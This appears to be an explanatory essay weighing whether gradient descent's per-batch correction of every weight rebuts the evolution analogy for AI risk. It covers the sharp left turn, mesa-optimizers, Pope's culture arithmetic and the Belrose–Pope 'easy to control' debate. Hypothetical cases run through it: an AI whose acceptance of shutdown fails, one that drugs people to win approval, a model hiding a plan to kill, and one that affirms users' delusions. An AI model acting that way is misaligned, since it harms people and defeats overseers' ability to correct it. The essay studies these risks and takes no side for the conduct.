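# Does gradient descent's step-by-step correction answer the evolution analogy for AI risk?

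## The evolution analogy and the terms of the dispute

The evolution analogy compares the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model with the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection has no foresight. It keeps the variants that leave more descendants, and over many generations it produced an animal that can plan ahead and learn within a single lifetime. People then got from stone tools to Moon rockets far too quickly for natural selection to respond. They also adopted contraception and diet soda, which do little to help them pass on their genes. Some writers on AI safety expect something similar to happen with AI, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Training an AI is also a blind process that keeps whatever scores well. If it produces a model that can work things out for itself, that model's abilities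 may outrun the process that made it, and it may have aims nobody asked for.

Critics of the analogy answer that training, unlike natural selection, adjusts the whole model at every step, so the model cannot change faster than training can correct it. Judging this answer requires a few terms and a distinction between how fast a learner changes and what goal it pursues.

### Training, deployment and the two kinds of learner

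A current AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training adjusts the weights to improve an objective, a quantity that a computer can calculate for each attempt. The objective can be a loss to reduce, such as how badly the model guessed the next word of a text, or a reward to increase, such as how well a grader rated its answer. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates how the loss depends on each weight and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For animals, the corresponding objective is reproductive fitness, or more exactly inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the copies of an individual's genes that relatives pass on.

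After training, a model is deployed for people to use. Its weights normally stay frozen from then on, whatever users type. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives up to a certain date but not what somebody told them yesterday. Within a single session, though, a deployed model has something like a memory in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once, including its own earlier output. A model can get better at a task because of what is in that window, such as worked examples or a record of its own failed attempts, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

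Two further terms apply to both animals and AI. The outer optimizer is the process that shapes a learner from outside, which is natural selection for animals and gradient descent for AI. The inner learner is a product of that process that itself learns, such as a brain or a model that adapts to its context.

### How the analogy developed

People had been comparing AI training to human evolution for years when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the comparison its standard technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They focus on the "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that itself searches through possible actions or plans for the ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. This is a narrower category than an inner learner, since a model can learn from its context without running any such search. They use evolution as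 an illustration, with selection as the outer process and brains as the optimizers it built, which do not share its objective. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn that it will not survive intense scrutiny.

Their more careful argument concerns why an outer optimizer would build an inner one in the first place, and the answer has a lot to do with speed. An outer optimizer can only fix behavior after the fact, whereas an inner one can adjust on the spot when something new turns up. Suppose the world contains N situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy, and the outer optimizer has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It spends f(x) of them on building a learner that can do x bits of optimizing by itself in whatever situation it meets, and spreads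 the remainder over all N situations. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As the world gets more varied, the first term shrinks and the second does not. To put invented numbers on it, let P be 1,000 and let every bit of on-the-spot optimizing cost 10 bits to build. In a world of 5 situations, building no learner at all gives each situation 200 bits, while spending everything on the learner gives 100. In a world of 100 situations the same two choices give 10 and 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and it is no more than that. Still, it suggests that the quickness of brains was no fluke. In a varied enough world, an outer optimizer does better by producing something that adapts faster than it can.

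The paper also explains why the product's aims would differ from the objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain takes far less computation. So selection built in proxies, such as food, pain, company and sex, that correlated with fitness in the ancestral environment and that a brain could act on directly. Early humans also could not learn from their senses that DNA existed, so the concept would have had to come through the genome, which can carry only limited information. The paper points out that gradient descent doesn't have this limit because it sets the weights directly, so one of the main differences that critics later emphasized was acknowledged from the start.

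The argument became more of a forecast in 2022, when Yudkowsky put speed near its center in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. By his rough reckoning, modern humans had a "takeoff" of 50,000 years, and their behavior still served fitness even when farming arrived, some 40,000 years in. That changed only late in the period, when many technologies, including contraception, appeared very quickly by the standards of natural selection, and many of the assumptions that had tied human behavior to fitness failed together. Yudkowsky expected critics to reply that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck. He answered that human evolution is the only observed case of an outer process producing a general intelligence, so anyone who sets it aside is ignoring the only warning available.

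A single case can show that something is possible but not which features of the case were responsible, and the disagreement is about those features. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), for instance, Pope attributes the human leap to people becoming able to pass knowledge on to their successors instead of losing nearly all of it at death. He thinks AI training never had that handicap.

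Soares named the forecast the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that at some point an AI will start to work well in domains far outside its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment (the fit between what it pursues and what its makers intended) will at the same moment prove shallow and fail to carry over. He imagines a company that trains its systems in many simulated worlds, teaches them to accept being switched off, checks their answers to moral questions, and concludes that alignment was easy. When the system then generalizes, it still thinks accurately, but its learned acceptance of shutdown fails.

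The asymmetry comes from what Soares calls an attractor well. Many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to reason and plan, because those lessons work everywhere, so a system that improves at all tends to learn them. Nothing comparable pulls its goals toward the ones its makers intended. In Yudkowsky's version, reality "hits back" at a false belief, through failed predictions, but not at a goal that merely happens to agree with the objective on every case tested so far. The left turn does not require an AI to rewrite itself. Soares notes that humans cannot redesign their own brains and still left the other animals behind. He says he is summarizing a position more than arguing for it, and he grants that developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can see trouble coming and change their methods.

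A few months later, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) clarified the claim about aims by separating two statements. The modest one is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. The much stronger one is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He tests the modest statement by asking whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A true fitness maximizer would readily agree.

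The fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", presents the analogy to general readers. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives its central example. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but selection left them with a liking for the taste of sugar, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. By the same logic, an AI trained to win human approval might find, once it had more power over its surroundings than in training, that drugging people wins approval more reliably than helping them does.

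The book's argument rests on proxies more than on speed. The supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* says that proxies diverge from the target once there is more intelligence and more technology to choose from. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that gradient descent and natural selection differ greatly as outer optimizers. They write in *Deep Differences* that, in practice, gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than selection writes into genes in a thousand generations. They do not find this reassuring. They argue that selection made some people honest partly because a small genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, and that a network with billions of weights is under much less pressure to use honesty as a shortcut.

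### Speed and aims

The analogy supports two claims that need separate evidence. The speed claim is that the inner learner gains abilities faster than its outer optimizer works. The aims claim is that the inner learner pursues something other than the outer optimizer's objective.

Either can hold without the other. A fast learner whose aims matched the objective exactly would be no problem, since it would only achieve the objective sooner. The squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* illustrate the opposite case. They hoard nuts because they have an urge to, and they know nothing about winter or genes. They don't aim at fitness, but their options hardly change from one century to the next, so the urge continues to serve fitness well enough.

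The aims claim also has critics. Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023), objects that evolution kept changing its selection criteria, whereas somebody training an AI to classify pictures would select for the same thing throughout. On this view, the analogy suggests, if anything, that AIs should be more likely than animals to do what their training selected for. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist argues that it is fairer to say selection favored people who mated, hunted, gathered and made allies, and that by and large people did come to want those things. Others doubt that people diverged much from what evolution selected for. As the review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) summarizes Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, most people still want children and have some,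 even if most countries are now well below the replacement rate of about 2.1 births per woman, and humanity has not died out.

Soares's modest statement still holds despite all of this. As the same review more or less puts it, only a very unusual person would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

 What remains open is the stronger one, about how much a mismatch of that kind would matter in an AI.

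The critics' reply about gradient descent is mainly about speed, but speed bears on worries about aims in two ways. The first is that a fast learner changes its own circumstances. People invented ice cream and hormonal birth control, neither of which existed on the savanna. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* calls this a self-generated distribution shift, meaning that the learner itself creates a difference between the situations it met in training and those it meets later. New abilities give the learner new options, and a proxy that matched the objective in training can diverge from it once those options exist.

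Second, speed determines how long a mismatch lasts once it appears. Selection still acts on humans. If some inherited trait leads people to have more children in a world with contraception, selection will favor it, but that takes many generations, and technology changes within one. An inner learner's slack is how much it can change before its outer optimizer corrects it, and humans have had an enormous amount.

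A toy case from Hubinger and colleagues shows why the dispute matters for AI. An agent learns to run through mazes to a door, and in training every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and it scores the same either way. The two goals lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the agent meets such a maze during training and runs to the red objects, it scores badly, and the next updates push against the habit. If it first meets one in deployment, with its weights frozen, it can keep running to red objects for as long as anyone uses it.

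*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* reworks the whole analogy along these lines, replacing natural selection with an imaginary designer who builds humans 100,000 years ago, tests them in the Africa of that time, and then leaves them alone until 2025. During that time, they don't get even the slow correction that selection provides. This is closer to a model with frozen weights than natural selection is, although developers, unlike the designer, can watch what their model does and step in.

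The dispute therefore comes down to two questions. The first is whether the reply works within training, where corrections are frequent but can act only on what the objective scores. The second is whether it also works during periods with no updates, when a model may still learn from its context and notes, and the size of the gap depends on how much of that learning it keeps.

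## How brains and culture outpaced natural selection

An antelope spends its life learning where the water is, which plants make it ill, and how close it can let a lion come. Natural selection uses almost none of this information, because it acts on the antelope only once, through the number of offspring the animal leaves. The genes those offspring inherit contain nothing the antelope learned, so its knowledge is lost when it dies. The next generation starts over with a slightly different mix of genes across the herd.

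Pope attributes the human leap to learning that passes between generations. In a single generation, the brains of a species together take many billions of learning steps, while selection takes one. In most species, only the result of selection's step reaches the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they learn by talking, demonstrating and writing things down, which gives the next generation better material to learn from.

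### Pope's arithmetic

Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time selection makes one. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, that still leaves the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

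The sum has this form:

speed of culture ÷ speed of selection = n × s × q

Here n is the number of brain updates per generation, s is the share of learning that gets passed on, and q is the number of generations of selection that one brain update equals. All three are assumptions. Pope assumes two updates per second, which he calls conservative, sets s to 1 in 10,000 for the sake of argument, and in effect sets q to 1, though he suspects it is higher. He also counts only one brain, although millions of people are learning at once, and mostly learning the same things.

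The share passed on is the least supported input, so it is the natural one to vary. At one part in a million, culture is still about 1,200 times faster than selection. At one part in 100 million it is 12 times faster, and the two are equally fast only when people pass on about one part in 1.2 billion. Pope could therefore be wrong about the share by a factor of many thousands and culture would still be faster, but the figure of 100,000 is very unreliable as an estimate.

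How much one generation of selection achieves isn't fixed either. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure it in bits, by how far selection has pushed a population away from where mutation and chance alone would have taken it. They prove that the gain per generation cannot exceed

k × N × C

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 when selection acts on both parents. To invent some numbers, a sexual species with 10,000 members and a C of 0.001 could gain at most 20 bits per generation. If a brain update were worth one bit, q would be 1/20, and Pope's ratio would fall to about 6,000. With a million members it would fall to about 60. These are ceilings, and strong selection stays well below them. Nobody knows what a brain update is worth in bits,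 either. But "one generation, one update" turns out to be a choice of units, and a different choice moves the answer by orders of magnitude.

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, directly compared 573 rates of change in artifacts, such as the thickness of pots and the length of projectile points, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Both kinds of change look slower when measured over longer intervals, so he compared them at equal intervals. Over one year, artifacts changed about 1.5 times as fast as animals. Over 1,000 years, they changed about six times as fast, with a typical artifact's dimensions shifting by 42 percent and a typical animal's by 6 percent.

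Perreault's figure of six is far below 100,000, but he measured something different. The length of a projectile point is a poor guide to how much its maker knew, and some of the animals in his data live for only months. When he measured change per generation instead of per year, culture changed faster over every interval. He also thinks his data miss the fastest cultural changes, because archaeologists often cannot tell a sudden change of style from the arrival of a new population. His study supports Pope's view that culture changes faster, but leaves open how much faster.

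The form of the calculation still holds. The gap depends on the number of steps the inner learner takes between corrections (n), multiplied by the share of the results that it keeps (s). Before culture, s was close to zero, so the size of n hardly mattered. A brain that learned ten times faster would have improved its owner's life but left the owner's grandchildren about where they would have been anyway. On this account, the human leap did not require brains to improve suddenly. Pope thinks they improved smoothly, with size and efficiency, and that the improvement made little difference until learning could accumulate across generations.

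### Slack

The term "slack" comes from a 2025 post, *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, which describes it as a gap in time, information and causation between learning and correction. All three gaps were wide for animals. Correction by natural selection came a generation late and relied on one noisy data point, whether the animal had reproduced. It changed the genes that build the next brain but did not change the brain that had done the learning.

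The term "slack" is useful, but the post applies it loosely. It describes culture as reducing the slack between generations. By the post's own definition, culture increased it, because people could now go on changing for thousands of years while selection barely moved. The post uses one word for two quantities: how much can change without correction, and how much of that change carries over to the next generation. An animal has a great deal of slack because it goes almost uncorrected for its whole life, but its successors start from roughly the same point it did. Culture let humans accumulate changes across generations.

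Nobody has a measure of slack for AI systems. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* suggests counting the computations a model makes between one rewarded action and the next, or somehow measuring the causal distance between a training signal and the parts of the model it changes. A measure would not settle the argument, though. One commenter on the post points out that people on Pope's side would concede if there were a lot of slack, but that finding only a little slack would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can or will use the chance to correct a model.

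### Three conditions for a repeat

Pope concludes that, for an AI to leap ahead for the same reasons humans did, its developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimizer whose own objective makes no mention of human values. In the human case this is the brain, which learns from its prediction errors and from proxies for fitness, never from fitness itself.
2. Give the inner optimizer about a billion times more optimization power than the outer one. The billion is n from the sum above, before any discount for what gets lost.
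3. Let the inner optimizer run without supervision, limits or intervention. Selection never steps in halfway through a life because somebody is learning the wrong things.

Pope compares splitting a training budget across millions of small models, each of which learns from scratch and is then deleted, to a carmaker fitting landmines as hubcaps. Even a developer who cared nothing for safety would avoid it because it wastes so much computation. The best known way to get a capable model from a given budget is to train one big one. Researchers have tried milder versions of training with an inner and an outer loop. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method for producing models that pick up new tasks quickly, whose inner loop used between 10 and 40 times more computation than its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

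Pope accepts that developers throw away each model's learning when they start training the next from random weights. He thinks this matters little, because each leading model uses so much more computation than the one before. Reusing all the old computation perfectly would speed up progress somewhat, but it wouldn't give developers access to a billion times more than they were already using, which is roughly the gain he thinks culture gave humans.

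Pope describes how developers used computation in 2023, and his evidence bears mostly on the second condition. He also wrote the list with training in mind, so a deployed model with frozen weights may fit it differently.

### Was transmission the whole story?

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of several replies, Jan Kulveit's *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), disputes the essay's biology. Animals pass things on outside the genome in many ways. Parents teach, young animals imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. They make up about 10 percent of the neurons in certain areas of the monkey brain, which looks to him like plenty of capacity for copying a parent. If any species could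 have gained hugely by expanding this kind of transmission, it is odd that only humans did.

He imagines a fantasy world in which the channel is wide enough from the start. An ancestor there who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. Fitness stays the same until somebody stumbles on the string, and then it jumps. Symbolic language might have been a discovery of this sort. Modern children's skill at absorbing knowledge is weak evidence that the ability came before culture, since some ten thousand generations of living with culture may have selected for it.

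Pope's answer is that other animals already pass on as much as their channels can carry. A young chimpanzee learns useful things from its mother, but they are roughly the same things her own mother taught her, so each generation gets the same head start, while human culture can keep growing. This preserves the distinction between humans and other animals, but it changes the explanation from how much a species transmits to whether its stock of knowledge grows, which Pope's calculation doesn't include.

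Jacob Cannell, commenting on Kulveit's post, puts the turning point where the transmission of knowledge starts to outweigh its loss at death. In a made-up example, each generation loses 10 percent of the knowledge it inherits. If new discoveries add back 9 percent, the stock shrinks, but if they add 11 percent, it doubles about every 70 generations. This fits Pope's view that brains improved smoothly, but it is less comforting than he suggests, because a small improvement near the threshold has very large effects.

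Whatever let knowledge accumulate had its most dramatic effects very late, which complicates any simple version of the story. Another commenter notes that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago without an impressive jump in technology, and that farming began only about 12,000 years ago, then arose independently in six places.

Steven Byrnes makes a different objection in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He thinks progress requires generating and transmitting ideas, selecting the good ones, and building new ideas on old ones without any fixed limit. He says Pope explains the first at length but leaves out the other two. A community that passed on every idea without judging any would fill up with nonsense. Healthy sciences drop refuted ideas from their textbooks, so students start with a better set of ideas.

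His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. They can do this because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, often before they have a proof. Byrnes calls this discernment and distinguishes it from testing ideas by experiment. Natural selection works purely by trial and error, while people also use discernment, which improves with practice.

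If Byrnes is right, s in Pope's sum has to be the share of transmitted information that is worth building on, and a learner with better judgment could raise it without transmitting any more. He also rejects the idea that the human leap was a single release of stored-up potential. People are still generating, selecting and accumulating ideas, and he expects the next 100,000 years to bring stranger changes than the last 100,000 did. If AI lacks a billion-fold reserve, as Pope argues, that would rule out one kind of jump but not an ongoing process like this one.

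### Whether the human case still counts as evidence

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, then we have no reason to bring up evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) replies that this standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent, since the mechanism is never quite the same twice.

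Mowshowitz also thinks the three conditions demand too much. An inner optimizer is just as dangerous if its developer made it by accident. It needs only enough of an advantage to win where it matters, not a billion-fold one, and it can be dangerous even under supervision if the supervision fails. He gives a good example of failed supervision from the human case. Selection does act on culture, and religious movements that demanded celibacy stayed small partly for that reason. But this check worked better when culture changed slowly, and it has not kept modern societies focused on having children.

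These objections partly apply to Pope's list, which covers what it would take to repeat the human leap through the same mechanism. He allows that AI progress could become very fast in other ways, for instance if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data. The objections are a good warning against reading the list as a safety test, because a developer could meet none of the three conditions and still lose control of a model.

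Mowshowitz then argues that we would surely be less worried about AI if civilization had developed steadily over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. If so, what actually happened should make us more worried.

Pope's answer, in the comments on Mowshowitz's post, uses probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that optimization processes in general tend to produce sharp left turns. Seeing the human leap multiplies the odds of G by

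P(leap | G) ÷ P(leap | not G)

As Pope reads Soares, the top number is close to 1 and the bottom one is close to 0, so the human case is strong evidence for G. Pope thinks the bottom number is also close to 1, because the leap would have happened whether or not G is true, once culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost at death. The ratio is then about 1, so the human case barely changes the odds.

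He agrees that evolution and AI training share some causes. For example, more optimization produces more progress in both. This principle predicts that existing trends in AI will continue, but it predicts a sudden leap in human history because culture released about a billion times more usable optimization in a short time.

The logic is sound, but it works only if the bottom number is very close to 1, and Kulveit's doubts weaken that assumption. If there were only an even chance that Pope's mechanism would have produced the leap by itself, the human case would double the odds of G. That is modest evidence, well short of what Soares needs, though Pope allows none. Mowshowitz granted later in the exchange that if the human leap was bound to happen for reasons both sides accept, there is no point in citing it, and they should argue about the mechanisms directly.

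## How gradient descent corrects every weight, and the argument built on it

The mechanism on the AI side fits on one line. At each step of training,

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. The weights with the steepest slopes move furthest. The developer picks a small number, the learning rate, to set the size of the step.

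For example, a model might have two weights, w1 and w2, and predict w1·x1 + w2·x2. Both weights start at 1, the input is (1, 2) and the right answer is 1. The model predicts 3, so its error is 2. The loss, defined here as half the squared error, is also 2. The slope of this loss for each weight is the error times that weight's input, so the gradient is (2 × 1, 2 × 2) = (2, 4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights fall by 0.2 and 0.4, to (0.8, 0.6). The model now predicts 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, which reduces its error from 2 to 1 and its loss from 2 to 0.5.

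The second weight moved twice as far because it multiplied a larger input and so affected the error more. Each further step on the same example halves the error. But a larger learning rate can increase the error. At 0.5, the weights would have jumped to (0, −1) and the prediction to −2, further from the right answer than at the start. Developers therefore take many small steps. Each step normally uses the average loss over a batch of examples, so the gradient is exact for that batch but only an estimate for the full training data.

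### Backpropagation

With two weights, the slopes are easy to find. In a network with many layers, a weight near the start affects the loss only through the later layers. One way to find its slope is to nudge it, run the network again and see how the loss changes. But that takes one run per weight, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion runs for a single step.

Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one run forward and one run back. Suppose an input of 2 passes through two weights in a row. The first weight is 3, which gives a middle value of 6, and the second is 0.5, which gives an output of 3. The right answer is again 1, so the error is 2, and that is also the slope of the loss with respect to the output. Now work backwards:

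- The second weight multiplied 6, so its slope is 2 × 6 = 12.
- The slope with respect to the middle value is 2 × 0.5 = 1.
- The first weight multiplied 2, so its slope is 1 × 2 = 2.

Each line reuses a number already calculated for a later part of the network, so nothing is calculated twice. This is the chain rule from calculus, which is why *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes backpropagation as a method that computes exact derivatives. The backward run takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward one, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion.

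Gradient descent computes a slope for every weight, but the slope can be zero. If x1 had been 0 in the two-weight example, w1 would not have changed. The same is true of the weights in any part of a network that doesn't affect the loss on the current batch.

### How much worse is a blind search?

Natural selection has no backward pass and relies on random mutations. The disadvantage is easier to see if we imagine training a network by picking a random direction in which to move all N weights, measuring the slope of the loss along that line, and stepping downhill.

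The gain from a step depends on the angle between the random direction and the gradient. The cosine of that angle is 1 if the two line up and 0 if they are at right angles, and at a given learning rate the gain is proportional to the cosine squared. With N weights, the squared cosines for any N directions at right angles to one another add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. A random choice doesn't favor any of these directions, so the expected squared cosine is 1/N. On average, the random step therefore makes half as much progress as the gradient step with two weights, and a billionth as much with a billion weights.

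Trying many directions and keeping the best one helps little. In a model with a billion weights, the best of a million random directions has a cosine with the gradient only about five times that of a typical one. Combining the results of all million trials works much better, giving a cosine of about 1/32, but it takes a million runs of the model. Backpropagation finds a better direction with one forward and one backward pass.

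Researchers call training without gradients zeroth-order optimization, and they find the same penalty. In *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026), replacing the exact gradient with one random-direction estimate multiplies the work required by a factor on the order of the number of dimensions. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) says such a method needs at most that factor more iterations when the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped).

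Random search sometimes does very well on large networks in practice, despite these results. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models of up to 8 billion weights using only random changes and scores. In each round they made 30 copies of a model, added random noise to all the weights of each copy, scored the copies on a task, and moved the original's weights in the direction of the noise that had scored well. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic. One 3-billion-weight model went from 10 percent accuracy to 60.5 percent. The best of the standard reinforcement learning methods they tried, all of which use gradients, got it to 32.5 percent. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies on far smaller networks, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) credits the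 result with overturning the belief that such methods need thousands of copies.

Thirty trials can steer billions of weights, perhaps because only a few directions matter for a given task in a model that is already good at language and arithmetic. The 1/N figure is correct about angles, but a step in mostly the wrong directions does harm only if the loss is sensitive to those directions. If the loss is sensitive to only a few, the search could take much larger steps, and N would greatly overstate its difficulty. *Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about the noise in these estimates. The noise normally grows in proportion to the number of weights, but if researchers confine the search to a small, well-chosen set of directions, it grows only with the size of that set.

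*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) fits this explanation. It found that large populations are necessary for pretraining, the first and longest stage, which starts with an untrained network. Also, the Countdown comparison was with reinforcement learning, in which the gradient is itself a noisy estimate based on the answers the model happened to produce. So gradient descent has an enormous advantage in building a capable network from scratch, and a smaller and less certain one in adjusting an existing network.

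### The critics' case

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope built a broad argument on this mechanism in "AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Steven Byrnes quotes its main passages in a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. The essay treats a child's brain as a black box and an AI as a white box. Parents and teachers cannot edit a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and sometimes the child rebels and does the opposite. An AI's developers can read and change every weight, and can calculate which changes would produce the behavior they want.

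Belrose and Pope apply this even to hidden motives. They argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would make it less likely to do so in future, because the circuits needed for the plan could be "dismantled and reconfigured" into circuits that directly improve performance. A circuit is a group of weights, and a plot that doesn't improve performance in training uses weights that could be doing something useful. If a small change would put them to better use, their slopes are not zero and the next step begins to make that change. But gradient descent responds only to small changes that lower the loss on the current examples.

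The term "white box" caused some confusion. Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that having a model's weights is very different from understanding what is going on inside it. Pope answered that the essay's argument has almost nothing to do with understanding, because white-box optimization controls a system better even if the person using it has no idea how the system works. He is right about the mechanism, since nobody needs to know what w1 stands for to calculate its slope. Byrnes would rather drop the term and agree that it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model said "apple" and not "banana", but that anyone who has the model can still run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do to a mouse.

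In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose says that the argument depends on developers aligning the AI with some form of white-box optimization, not on future AI resembling today's language models. Belrose thinks, though, that even with prompts alone, developers would be better placed to steer an AI than people are to steer other people.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) of the company Mechanize focus more on what each process can change. They point out that selection operates only on the genome, so it can favor a motive only so far as genes can produce it. They compare this to training a program that then trains a neural network. The network could well develop quirks that nobody could predict from the goal used to train the program, but we could learn little from those quirks about a network that developers train directly.

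They think human learning is a closer parallel to gradient descent, because it changes the connections that produce behavior. They argue that you do get what you train for, in the sense that someone raised in a culture where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

This parallel helps them less than it seems to. Byrnes had already objected to a similar passage in Belrose and Pope's essay. He thinks children absorb their culture largely because evolution gave them drives to fit in and to imitate people they admire. To him, crediting parents with raising kind adults sounds almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the moneylending example shows what happens when a learner already wants to belong, and an AI might not start with that desire.

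Byrnes also notes that a person can harbor a secret desire for years, and think millions of thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. If human learning is the closest parallel to gradient descent, this is a reason to doubt that training would dismantle a hidden plan. But he guesses that the brain edits desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent, in which case we can learn little about AI from either this evidence or the moneylending example. Belrose replies that there is no reason to expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and asks how anyone knows that it isn't doing so.

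One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests a different analogy, selective breeding. Breeders selected dogs for traits they wanted, including getting along with people. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. Breeders even produced teacup dogs, which would not have survived long among wolves. On this view, it makes no sense to fault a dog for failing to maximize its fitness, because the breeder was selecting for something else. AI developers are like breeders because they choose the training text and decide what to reward.

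The comparison's own proposer warns that a superintelligent dog might not want what people want. It might prefer ideal owners who would love it and play with it more than any human does, and replace humanity with them.

Put together, the critics' case runs roughly as follows:

1. After every batch, gradient descent calculates a slope for every weight and adjusts the weights accordingly.
2. Those weights are what produce the model's behavior, including any plans or motives it has.
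3. So if part of the model makes its performance worse, or ties up weights that could improve it, training starts to change that part straight away, before it can develop far.
4. Developers choose the examples and the objective, so they can reward the behavior they want.
5. Natural selection corrected humans once a generation, could change only their genes, and favored whatever left more descendants.
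6. Therefore, the way humans outran natural selection gives no reason to expect that a model in training will outrun gradient descent, or that it will end up with aims far from those its training rewarded.

### Frequency, reach and choice of objective

This argument combines three separate advantages: how often the outer optimizer corrects the learner, which parts of the learner it can change, and who chooses the objective. The processes that people compare with AI training differ in which of these advantages they have.

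| Process | When it corrects | What it can change | Who or what sets the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Once a generation | The genome | Nobody |
| Selective breeding | Once a generation | The genome | The breeder |
| Learning in a human brain | Throughout life | Connections between neurons | Largely, drives that evolved |
| Gradient descent | After every batch | Every weight | The developer |

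How often a model is corrected bears most directly on the speed claim. Pope calculates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates between one correction by selection and the next. The equivalent number for an AI depends on the kind of training. A model learning to predict text gets a correction after each batch, but one learning to do long tasks may get none until a grader scores the finished work. If it writes 100,000 words before then, and each word counts as one step, it goes 100,000 steps without a correction. The human number is about 12,000 times larger, but 100,000 steps is still enough for a model to learn something from its own notes before the next update.

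Developers also correct models on a slower cycle. Barnett and colleagues attribute the improvement in OpenAI's language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 largely to the company releasing them, seeing what went wrong and patching the problems in later versions. This can deal with problems that developers didn't anticipate when they chose the training objective, but it takes months and relies on somebody noticing the problems.

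Natural selection acts only on genes, however often it acts. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, which lets selection act on their genes about 26,000 times a year. If selection had somehow worked on humans every day, it would have adjusted the instructions for building brains every day without changing what those brains had learned. This is why the point about the genome is the strongest part of the critics' case. In training, the only counterpart to that learned knowledge, which the outer optimizer cannot change, is whatever the model picks up from its context between updates.

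The choice of objective bears on the aims claim, and the frequency and reach of gradient descent's corrections help only if that objective is a good one. If developers reward replies that users enjoy, training may produce a model that agrees with a user's delusions. Gradient descent would then be working as it should, adjusting every weight at every step, but it would be producing the wrong behavior, and a slower and clumsier process might do less damage.

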